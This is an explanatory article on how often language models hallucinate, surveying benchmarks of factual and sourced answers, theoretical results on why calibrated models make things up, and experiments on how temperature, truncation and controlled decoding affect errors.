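The cautious model has a far lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.2, but a larger share of the answers it gives are wrong. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, comes third on the firm's list with a rate of 8%. A model that size cannot know much, so its low rate probably also comes from declining to answer.

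Whether caution is worth the lost answers depends on how much harm a mistake does. Compared with a hypothetical Gemini-like model that gets 60 questions right and 1.6 wrong, Fable 5.2 gives 19 more right answers and about 10 more wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice unless a wrong answer does nearly twice as much harm as a right answer does good, as it often will in medicine or law.

There is little sign that developers have inflated their scores by training on the 10% of questions that the firm has made public. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

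### Long answers with sources

People also use chatbots for long, sourced explanations, where a single reply can contain dozens of claims. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this use with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the research-paper questions concern papers with only 5 to 30 citations. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, for three turns per conversation. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

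An automated judge then checks the replies. For law, research and medicine, it works in four steps:

- A language model extracts individual claims, each with its citation. The judge examines five per reply.
- It searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds, and stops early if it has enough.
- It opens the most relevant sources in full, including PDFs, and picks out the passages that bear on the claim.
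- It decides whether the cited source exists and whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as hallucinated.

Reading the sources in full matters because a model can cite a real paper but make up its contents. An older judge, SAFE, uses only search-engine snippets, so it can miss evidence deep inside a document.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten replies. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of decisions about whether a reference was correct and 87.9% of decisions about content. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions, so the judge did nearly as well as a second person would. But the sample was small and came entirely from the research questions. If every disagreement over content went the same way, a measured rate of 30% could mean a true rate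 of 18% or 42%, although errors in both directions would partly cancel.

Fan and colleagues tested models from 2025, and the table gives a selection of their results. The figures for law, research and medicine are percentages of claims. The figures for coding are percentages of replies in which the judge found at least one invented package, function or argument.

| Model | Average | Law | Medicine | Research | Coding |
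|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 38.2 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.0 |

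The best result was 30.2%, for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, but the results include only two models with search. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge could not open the links it returned.

The averages mix rates per claim with rates per reply. Opus 4.5 with search hallucinated in about 29% of medical claims and about 29% of coding replies. If each medical claim carried an independent 29% risk, a reply with five claims would contain at least one hallucination 82% of the time, though errors probably cluster, so the true figure is likely to be lower. Without coding, the average for Opus 4.5 is about 31% with search and 71% without it, so search helped with sourced claims even more than the overall averages suggest.

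These rates also overstate how often the models wrote something false. A true statement counts as hallucinated if the cited source does not support it, and a model working from memory has to recall both the fact and its source. In the research questions, Opus 4.5 without search gave a faulty reference for 38.6% of claims, and the content failed the check for 83.9%. Search cut these figures to 7.0% and 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search reduced faulty references from 28.1% to 6.4% but left 51.6% of claims without support in the source. Fan and colleagues suggest that the two models differ because Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, whereas GPT more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that it could not open from the links. Part of Claude's lead may therefore come from citing easier sources.

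More reasoning did not reliably reduce hallucination. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 46.4% of claims with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reasoned longer wrote more detailed replies with more references, which gave them more opportunities to be wrong. Changing the temperature also made little difference.

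In the three subjects with citations, models hallucinated more in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply appeared again later in the conversation, which is the snowball fault on a larger scale. In coding, models hallucinated less in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to how the coding conversations tended to start with a broad request and narrow to fixing one function.

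They also asked 350 short questions about obscure or made-up things, such as little-known artworks and non-existent papers. Models were more likely to abstain on the made-up items and to guess about the obscure ones. Obscure items may appear in the training data just often enough to prompt a guess, while made-up ones don't appear at all. A test of obscure facts will therefore produce much higher hallucination rates than one about famous facts or obvious nonsense.

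### Easy questions, and answers from a supplied document

On easier tests, models of the same generation made few mistakes. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions with one indisputable answer each, and Fan and colleagues cite a result of 95.1% correct for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. About 3% of the test's items are probably faulty, so many of the remaining misses may be due to errors in the test. The 1% figure for GPT-5 models comes from LongFact, which tests long answers on well-documented topics, and was achieved without browsing. GPT-5's rate on HalluHard was 72%, partly because the questions were more obscure and each claim also needed a source that supported it.

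Everyday questions seem to be among the easier ones for chatbots. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The answers to many of the questions were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation on sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But chatbots presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Users would have little reason to suspect these mistakes. Twenty-two questions are too few to give a general error rate.

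Giving a model a document to work from usually helps if the document is correct. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested twelve models on questions whose accepted answers had changed, for instance because medical advice had been reversed. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly. After seeing one outdated document, it abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The effect appeared in every model and subject, and larger models were no safer than smaller ones. The effect was weakest on software questions, where models abandoned 17% to 35% of their correct answers.

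It is unclear whether those 74 answers should count as hallucinations. AA-Omniscience would penalise them because they are false, but a judge that checks claims against a cited source, as HalluHard's does, would accept them because the document supports them. To reduce these errors, a developer has to improve the documents or train the model to rely on them less. Making answers more faithful to the source would only reinforce them.

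### Have invented references disappeared?

Invented references are the best-known kind of hallucination, and there is strong evidence that they have become rarer. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. They used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend line to each effect. They counted a finding as expired if its trend line had fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect by 30 September 2026. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

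In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented citations, though some models still do. The 2023 finding is classed as "expired", but a finding can expire when the effect falls to a fifth of its original size, in this case 11%, and the effect can remain strong in individual models. The best models are well below 11%. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, Turner (2026) interprets the results as showing that current frontier models invent citations at a rate at or near zero.

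Models still hallucinated in niche subjects and invented software package names, though less than before. This fits HalluHard, where models had the most trouble with obscure facts. The disappearance of fake citations from one set of literature reviews is therefore weak evidence of how models handle a specialist's questions.

The results of another study from the autumn of 2026, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), seem much less encouraging. It measured whether references were bibliographically accurate, a stricter standard than whether the work exists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at producing verifiable references, but named the correct authors less than half as often. Claude Opus 4.8 invented references in the smallest share of all responses, partly because it answered only about half the time. Only two of the 26 models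 ever declined to answer. The models named here are also older than Claude Sonnet 5.5, so both studies can be right.

Measured hallucination rates depend on what counts as an error. In an older experiment reported by Nature, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental-health disorders, with 176 references in all. The model invented nearly 20% of them, and 45% of the genuine ones contained errors, often a wrong identifier. Counting every flawed reference, rather than only the invented ones, raises the error rate to about 56%. The rate also varies by topic. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a 2025 study that found a rate of just 0.6% for academic references when researchers asked ChatGPT about topics with a broad scientific consensus.

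### The trend, and why there is no overall rate

Hallucination rates are falling quickly on tests that researchers have repeated. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The leader, Claude Opus 4.1, had a net score slightly above zero, compared with 67 for Fable 5.2 a year later. The improvement is probably larger than the gap between those scores, because version 1.1 of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

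Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate at the launch, at 26% or 28% (the announcement gives both figures). The rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three times as high, and the best Gemini 4 models are now at about 4%. Greater knowledge alone probably doesn't explain that drop, since the rate covers only questions a model did not get right. The newer models must abstain much more often on those questions.

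Published research tends to lag behind these changes. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,864 comparative studies of language models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the results appeared. In 2026, 69% of evaluations covered models that were at least a year old. Queen and Zou found that most of the effects they retested had substantially weakened or vanished within 15 months of publication, so a new paper may report a higher hallucination rate than the latest models have. HalluHard's figures may also be out of date. Its best configuration used Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models, and the rates for current models with search may be considerably lower.

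Even completely up-to-date tests would not give a single overall hallucination rate, because people ask different questions. Suppose a model gets 1% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones wrong. Someone who asks a hard question one time in 20 would get a wrong answer about 2.5% of the time. A lawyer or researcher whose questions are half hard would get one 15.5% of the time. Longer replies widen the gap further, because each added claim could also be wrong.

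## Does decoding cause hallucination, or only reveal it?

Suppose a model gives one answer to a question a probability of 70% and another answer 30%, and is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the more probable answer, so it is wrong 30% of the time. Pure sampling picks the less probable answer 30% of the time. It is therefore right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases and wrong in 42%, so decoding by sampling adds 12 percentage points of error compared with greedy decoding.

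A model asked for the birthday of someone who never appeared in its training data might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Greedy decoding and pure sampling would then both be wrong 99.7% of the time. Decoding does not add to the error, because the probabilities contain no information that a better decoder could use to pick the right date.

The table gives the error rates for these two cases and for a third, in which one answer has many unlikely alternatives. The model is calibrated in all three.

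| Probabilities | Greedy decoding | T = 0.5 | T = 1 (pure sampling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 30% | 36% | 42% |
| One answer at 50%, fifty at 1% each | 50% | 51% | 74.5% |
| 365 dates, all equal | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The middle row is nearly the worst case for the error that sampling adds. Suppose an answer depends on one choice, and a calibrated model gives its favourite probability m. Greedy decoding always picks the favourite, so it errs with probability 1 − m. Pure sampling picks the favourite with probability m, and the favourite is right with probability m, so sampling is right at least m² of the time. Sampling therefore adds at most m − m² to the error rate, which peaks at 25 percentage points when m is 50%. Its error rate is always less than twice that of greedy decoding, and the error that remains under greedy decoding comes from the model's probabilities.

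In most tests of assistants, adjusting the temperature changes the error rate by only a few percentage points. Most of their hallucinations therefore seem to come from the probabilities the model assigns, although decoding contributes in some settings.

### Why a model that has learned well still makes things up

Kalai and colleagues make the main theoretical case against blaming the decoder. They consider a base model whose training text contains no errors at all, and prove a lower limit on how often it will produce errors anyway. Their idea is that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it, because a model that writes only valid text must in effect have ruled out all the invalid alternatives. The result is:

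err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The terms have these meanings:

- V is the set of plausible texts that are valid and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- err is the total probability that the model gives to the texts in E, which is how often pure sampling produces an error.
- err_iiv is the misclassification rate on a test called "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test items come from the training distribution, and the other half are random picks from E. The model's own probabilities act as the classifier, which accepts a text as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|.
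- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above this threshold and the share of real text that does.

In the birthday example, one date is valid and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all. That includes the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 50%. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula then gives a lower limit of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 = 99.7%, which is also the actual error rate.

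The proof deals separately with texts above and below the threshold. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are the errors it accepts. Each such error has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|. The model's total probability of producing these errors is therefore at least twice their contribution to err_iiv.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. Doubling their weight in the test gives the share of real text that lies below the threshold. The model must put the same share of its output there, give or take δ. Valid texts can account for very little of that output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. Adding these to the errors above the threshold gives the formula.

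The limit is useful only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining tends to make it so. If we scale all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together, the slope of the training loss equals δ, apart from its sign. If δ were not zero, this simple rescaling would improve the model, so training would not yet have reached even a local minimum. Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

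The formula gives no useful lower limit for true-or-false questions, where |V| / |E| equals 1, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice. The formula also concerns pure sampling, whereas greedy decoding in effect turns the model into one that puts all its probability on a single date per person. Over many unknown birthdays, δ then rises to almost 1 and the lower limit on the error rate falls to just below zero, although the actual rate is still 99.7%. The simpler argument for greedy decoding is that if nothing in the training data distinguishes the true date, any rule that always names a date will be right once in 365 tries on average.

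A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, and describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would imitate human text very poorly, so its δ would be large. Their theorem therefore implies that a model that imitates text well will make errors, but it doesn't rule out using fine-tuning or controlled decoding to move the model away from imitation.

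### Facts that appear only once

The same reasoning gives a rough forecast of how often a base model will hallucinate about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no rule can predict. The forecast uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the catch, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%.

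The same is true of facts in training text. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large training set concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of future birthday statements will concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. A calibrated model will mention these people about as often as real text does, and it can only guess their dates. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect such a model to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

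The number of facts the model saw only once provides an estimate of how many it never saw. The model need not forget the facts it saw once. The proof that the estimate is nearly exact uses a model that memorises every birthday it has seen, including those it saw once, and guesses only the rest.

The exact lower limit on the hallucination rate, which holds with probability of at least 99%, is the share of facts seen once, minus 2/|E|, minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, minus δ, where N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, if the share is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the limit is 18.9% with a billion examples but only 7.7% with a million. The result also assumes error-free training text and one way to write each fact, and Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination where these assumptions fail.

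Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version without prompts or the option of abstaining. Their example of an arbitrary fact is a post about a meal, such as the tuna sandwich someone had for lunch last Tuesday. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should make up about half of the meal posts it writes.

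They also said that the theory gives no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about facts that appear many times, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. They counted references to books and articles among the frequent facts, because publishers, authors and indexes repeat them. They suggested that models might invent references for other reasons, such as limited capacity, which better models or training methods could fix. That has held up well, since Queen and Zou found that the best models of 2026 rarely invented citations in their literature reviews.

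There is also no statistical reason for a model to misreport a document in the prompt. Kalai and Vempala point out that if statements can be checked against the source, the false ones can be filtered out.

### Is writing one token at a time to blame?

A popular explanation for hallucination is that language models are merely autocomplete. A model writes "Adam Kalai was born on" because that is a natural way to start a sentence, and it then has to supply a date even if it hasn't learned the correct one.

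Both theoretical papers reject token-by-token generation as a statistical explanation for hallucination. Any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-token probabilities, and sampling the tokens in turn produces each document exactly as often as drawing whole documents would. The training objective is also the same, since the log-probability of a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Before producing "was born on", a perfect predictor would already account for how likely a true date was to follow. Kalai and colleagues note that "any human speaker produces one word at a time".

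This argument deliberately ignores computation. Kalai and Vempala accept that generating text one token at a time may cause problems for transformers, the networks behind current language models, because they can do only a limited amount of computation per token. They also note that training text rarely contains a retraction such as "actually never mind, I have no idea", so a model that has started a sentence it cannot finish truthfully has few examples of how to abandon it.

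Some errors occur because the model cannot represent the right answer. Trigram models, an older kind of language model, predict each word from the previous two. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only the words "out of", so "her mind" has the same probability after both, and so does "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, any decoder that uses only those probabilities must get half the answers wrong.

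DeepSeek-V3 shows a similar, more recent fault when it fails to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which it receives as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out first and counts reliably. It does better because it writes more before it answers, not because it picks tokens differently.

### Why training has not taught models to stop guessing

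Post-training does not have to imitate text, so it could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers discourage this by using tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing someone's birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Under this scoring, a model that always guesses will beat an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

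They examined ten influential benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming and other subjects, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale, and may still rank "I don't know" below an answer that is partly made up. They think adding a few hallucination tests would not help much while the main benchmarks still reward bluffing.

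Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. Someone who is exactly 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points from answering, so answering raises the expected score only above that level of confidence. (They give the deduction at 75% as 2 points, but the formula makes it 3.) AA-Omniscience's one-point deduction corresponds to a threshold of 50%, although Kalai and colleagues would also want the instructions to state the threshold.

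They argue from incentives and did not train models under different scoring rules to see how much the guessing changed. The rise in abstention among recent models on AA-Omniscience shows that developers can reduce guessing, but not that scoring had kept it common.

If the argument is right, it also explains why the usual decoding settings do little to reduce guessing. Training that rewards answers lowers the probability of "I don't know", so greedy decoding will never select it and sampling will select it only rarely.

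### What random choice and early commitment add

The best theoretical case for attributing hallucination to decoding comes from long answers. Suppose a calibrated model assigns 97% probability to its top answer for each of 20 independent facts in a biography, and spreads the other 3% thinly over many alternatives. Greedy decoding gets at least one fact wrong in 46% of biographies. Pure sampling almost doubles the error rate per fact, from 3% to 5.9%, and gets at least one wrong in 70% of biographies. Most of these extra errors come from sampling a low-probability alternative, so a lower temperature would remove many of them.

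Truncation prevents false statements less reliably than it prevents nonsense. Finlayson and colleagues' guarantee excludes only impossible continuations, and a wrong birthday is a possible one. With 365 equally likely dates, nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 keeps 329 of them and is still right only once in 365 tries. In the middle row of the table, which has one favourite and fifty unlikely answers, the same setting keeps forty of the fifty. This lowers the error rate only from 74.5% to 71.8%, whereas lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts it to 51%.

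Truncating more severely reduces variety. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

Decoding can also do harm by committing to an early mistake, which then snowballs. The 1,500 questions that Zhang and colleagues used to provoke this in ChatGPT and GPT-4 were of three kinds, with 500 of each:

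- Is this number prime? All the numbers were primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer was always "Yes".
- Was there ever a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college? The answer was always "No".
- Is there a series of flights from one city to another, given a list of 12 flights among 14 cities? The answer was again always "No".

The correct answer was fixed so that every mistake would lead to an easily checked claim, such as a false factor, a senator with the wrong college or an unlisted flight. Theoretical results suggest that a transformer cannot solve large versions of the prime and flight problems within a single token. Yet GPT-4 began 95.7% of its answers with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT 98.4%, which left no room for reasoning beforehand. ChatGPT was right 39.9% of the time and GPT-4 only 16.6%.

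Both models rejected most of their own supporting claims in fresh sessions. But all of these claims were false, so a model that tended to answer "No" would also have done well. That tendency could explain the result for the prime numbers, where the original mistakes were also a wrong "No". It is a less likely explanation for the senators and flights, where the models had wrongly answered "Yes" to the original question.

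The experiment separates two kinds of error. The false supporting claims depend on the text already written, since the models usually rejected them when asked about them separately. The wrong first word was the one the model rated most probable, because the main experiment used greedy decoding. If a model had given the wrong word a probability of 60% and the right word 40%, greedy decoding would always have picked the wrong one, but sampling at a temperature of 0.9 would have picked the right one about 39% of the time. Error rates stayed about as high at 0.9 as with greedy decoding, so the models must have given the wrong word a much higher probability than the right one on most questions.

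Snowballing in this experiment therefore began with a bad distribution, and the decoder contributed by committing to the first word with no way to revise it. When the models worked step by step before answering, errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10% on the prime numbers and 30% on the flights.

No one appears to have published a rerun of this experiment on recent models. Reasoning models should be less vulnerable to this problem. Apart from Sinha and colleagues' test with planted errors, the nearest recent evidence is Fan and colleagues' count of repeated faulty references, which varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 faulty references in its first replies (4%). GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (20%) with reasoning off and 19 of 152 (12.5%) with reasoning on.

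Fan and colleagues take the repetition as a sign that models build on their own mistakes. But a model that has learned a wrong reference might give it again even without its earlier reply in context. Asking the follow-up question in a fresh session, as Zhang and colleagues did with their false claims, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### Does a lower temperature reduce hallucination?

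If unlucky draws caused much of the hallucination in current models, lowering the temperature should reduce it substantially. The largest test of this is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), from the AI vendor Kamiwaza. Roig ran 35 open-weight models, with 1 billion to 480 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs per setting. The experiments used 172 billion tokens, almost all of them from documents that the models read.

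Roig filled a database with invented facts and then used templates to turn it into documents, so a program could score every answer against the database without human or AI judges. Some questions were about facts in the documents. Others were about people or things that did not exist, or about details missing from a particular document, and any specific answer to these counted as a fabrication. The documents came in sets of about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens, though only 11 of the models could take the longest sets.

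Roig compared the four temperatures in 90 settings, each a combination of model, document length and type of hardware. A temperature of 0 gave the highest overall accuracy in 54 of them (60%) and the lowest fabrication rate in 42 (47%). Roig concludes that setting the temperature to 0, as is usually advised, can increase hallucination "for the majority of models".

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it compares one temperature with the best of three others. If temperature made no difference, each of the four would have the lowest fabrication rate in about 22 of the 90 settings by chance. A temperature of 0 had the lowest rate almost twice as often. The 90 settings are not independent, since the same models recur with different document lengths and hardware, so the exact strength of this evidence is hard to judge. Still, someone choosing one temperature without testing would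 have more reason to choose 0 than these percentages suggest, at least for accuracy and fabrication.

The size of the effect matters more than the number of wins. With the shortest documents, overall accuracy typically differed by about 2 points between a model's best and worst temperatures, compared with over 70 points between the best and worst models. Some models were more sensitive to temperature. Llama 3.1 405B varied by 7.9 points and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B by 8.8. Small differences in fabrication rates can also be noise. At a temperature of 0, the same Qwen3 model had fabrication rates of 24.0% and 21.6% on two servers with the same kind of hardware.

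Comparing two models shows how little of the problem lies in decoding. At their best temperatures, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B found facts in the shortest documents almost equally well, scoring 91.5% and 90.2%. But when the requested fact did not exist, GLM 4.5 Air made up an answer 3.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 49.5% of the time. Roig attributes such gaps to training. Kalai and Vempala's theory gives no statistical reason for such errors, because the model can check the documents. A learned habit of always answering is therefore a more likely cause.

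Document length also had a larger effect than temperature. The lowest fabrication rate of any model rose from 1.2% with the shortest documents to 3.2% with the middle length and 10.3% with the longest, although fewer models were tested on the longer documents. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7.0% to 69.5%.

### Repetition loops at low temperature

At a temperature of 0, some models also fell into loops on long documents, repeating themselves until they reached the output limit. The table shows the percentage of answers that reached the limit for four of the most affected models. Roig counted all of these as loops, so the figures may include a few answers that were merely long.

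| Model and document length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05 | 10.64 | 6.34 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200,000 tokens | 4.80 | 4.21 | 3.00 | 1.82 |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64 | 3.79 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

This is the strongest effect of temperature in the study, and it favours higher temperatures, as in Pipis and colleagues' tests of reasoning models. Although a loop is not a hallucination, it leaves the user without a usable answer, so Roig suggests a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise. Most models had almost no loops with the shortest documents, so the results give little reason to avoid a temperature of 0 when documents are short.

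### Other temperature experiments

Commercial models are harder to test because their developers may restrict the temperature setting. When Fan and colleagues ran HalluHard, users could not change the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Google strongly recommended leaving Gemini 3's temperature at 1 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse reasoning.

Changing the temperature made almost no difference to the average hallucination rate in the two models where it could be varied. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average rate of 60.0% at a temperature of 0 and 59.6% at 1. GLM-4.7 had rates of 77.1% at 0, 77.2% at 0.6 and 77.5% at 1. Rates within a single subject moved by up to 5 points, but not in a consistent direction. For example, GLM-4.7's rate on legal questions was lowest at 0.6 and highest at 1. A 2025 study of clinical questions also found that setting the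 temperature to 0 did not significantly reduce hallucination.

Two studies of small models do report an effect, though neither is strong evidence. In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B describe molecules at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and the descriptions became less factually consistent as the temperature rose. However, they measured consistency against another language model's descriptions, so a true statement could count as inconsistent if the other model had not made it. Most of the general-purpose models they tested also scored between 7% and 14% for consistency at the default temperature of 0.6, so a lower temperature may have made descriptions that were mostly wrong, or at least very different from the reference, slightly less so.

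In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) found effects in both directions. They asked GPT-4.1-nano to adapt 25 invented résumés to job advertisements and counted the errors it introduced, such as listing software that did not exist when the person held the job. The table gives the average number of errors per résumé, with and without safeguards that included stricter instructions and automatic checks.

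| Temperature | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.48 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 2.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 1.72 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.24 |

Without safeguards, errors became less common as the temperature rose from 0 to 0.7. Most involved cloud services from a provider that the original job had not used, and the advertisements were written to invite such additions. If the model's most probable tokens were those that matched the advertisement, greedy decoding would have added these services most consistently. The fault would then lie in the model's distribution, and lowering the temperature would increase the errors. But the margin of error at a temperature of 0 was ±1.50 errors per résumé, wide enough to cover all the other results in that column.

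With safeguards, errors doubled between temperatures of 0 and 1, but only from three to six in total. One of the automatic checks used the same software as the test that counted the errors, so errors of that type could not appear in the second column. The safeguards seem to have mattered far more than the temperature, though their exact benefit is uncertain.

### Why temperature has so little effect on assistants

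The calibrated model at the start had an error rate 12 points higher under pure sampling, but real assistants usually show a much smaller change. Yang and colleagues' finding that post-training leaves very few plausible tokens at each step suggests why. Suppose an assistant gives one answer a probability of 98%, although such answers are right only half the time. Greedy decoding errs 50% of the time, and pure sampling errs at most 51% of the time, because it picks a different answer only 2% of the time. This overconfidence limits the errors that sampling adds, but it also means the probabilities available to the decoder don't reflect how uncertain the answer is.

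Base models should be more sensitive to temperature than assistants, because they are better calibrated and spread their probability more widely. Yang and colleagues' exam results fit this, as pure sampling lowered their large base model's accuracy far more than the matching assistant's. But the exams were multiple-choice, and the temperature experiments on made-up facts and sources mostly used assistants. Few experiments have tested how much a large base model's hallucination rate depends on temperature.

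## How does controlled decoding work?

Temperature and truncation help little when the model gives the wrong token a high probability, so controlled decoding adds information from outside the model. At each step, a second, usually smaller model estimates how the text will turn out if the decoder picks a given token. The decoder then shifts probability towards the tokens with better predicted outcomes.

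Most methods multiply each token's probability by a factor, then rescale the results to add up to 1. They differ in where the factor comes from. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) derives its factor from an explicit goal, which makes the trade-offs easy to see.

### The central rule

A reward function gives every finished text a number, such as 1 if it is clean and 0 if it is toxic. For an unfinished text, V(z) is the expected reward if the decoder adds token z and the original model then writes the rest. With rewards of 0 and 1, V(z) is the chance that the finished text is clean. A prefix scorer is a model that estimates V from unfinished text.

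Always picking the token with the highest V would produce very clean text, but much of it might be irrelevant or meaningless. Mudgal and colleagues therefore weigh the gain in expected reward against the drift from the original model. For each next token, they look for the probabilities π that maximise

J(π) = λ · [Σ π(z) V(z) − Σ p(z) V(z)] − Σ π(z) ln(π(z) / p(z))

Here p(z) is the original model's probability for token z, and each sum runs over the vocabulary. The bracket is the gain in expected reward. The last sum is the KL divergence, which measures drift in units called nats. For example, discarding texts that make up half of a model's probability, while keeping the relative probabilities of the rest, causes a drift of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With a larger λ, more drift is acceptable for the same gain in reward.

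The best probabilities are

q(z) = p(z) · e^(λV(z)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) · e^(λV(y))

The proof takes only a few lines. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives λV(z) = ln(q(z) / p(z)) + ln Z. Substituting this into J(π) makes the p(z) inside the logarithms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = −Σ π(z) ln(π(z) / q(z)) + ln Z − λ Σ p(z) V(z)

Only the first term depends on π. It is minus the KL divergence between π and q. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so J is largest only when π = q. In practice, at a temperature of 1, the decoder adds λV(z) to each token's logit and then applies the softmax.

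### A worked example

Suppose the model has three candidate tokens and λ is 5.

| Token | Original probability | Chance of a clean ending (V) | e^(5V) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 90.0 | 45.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 20.1 | 6.0 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.99 | 141.2 | 28.2 | 0.36 |

The products add up to 79.3, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Without control, the chance of a toxic ending is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 17%. With the new probabilities it is 9%, and the drift is 0.17 nats. Both percentages assume that the original model writes everything after this token without control.

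A larger λ removes more toxicity, but each further reduction costs more drift.

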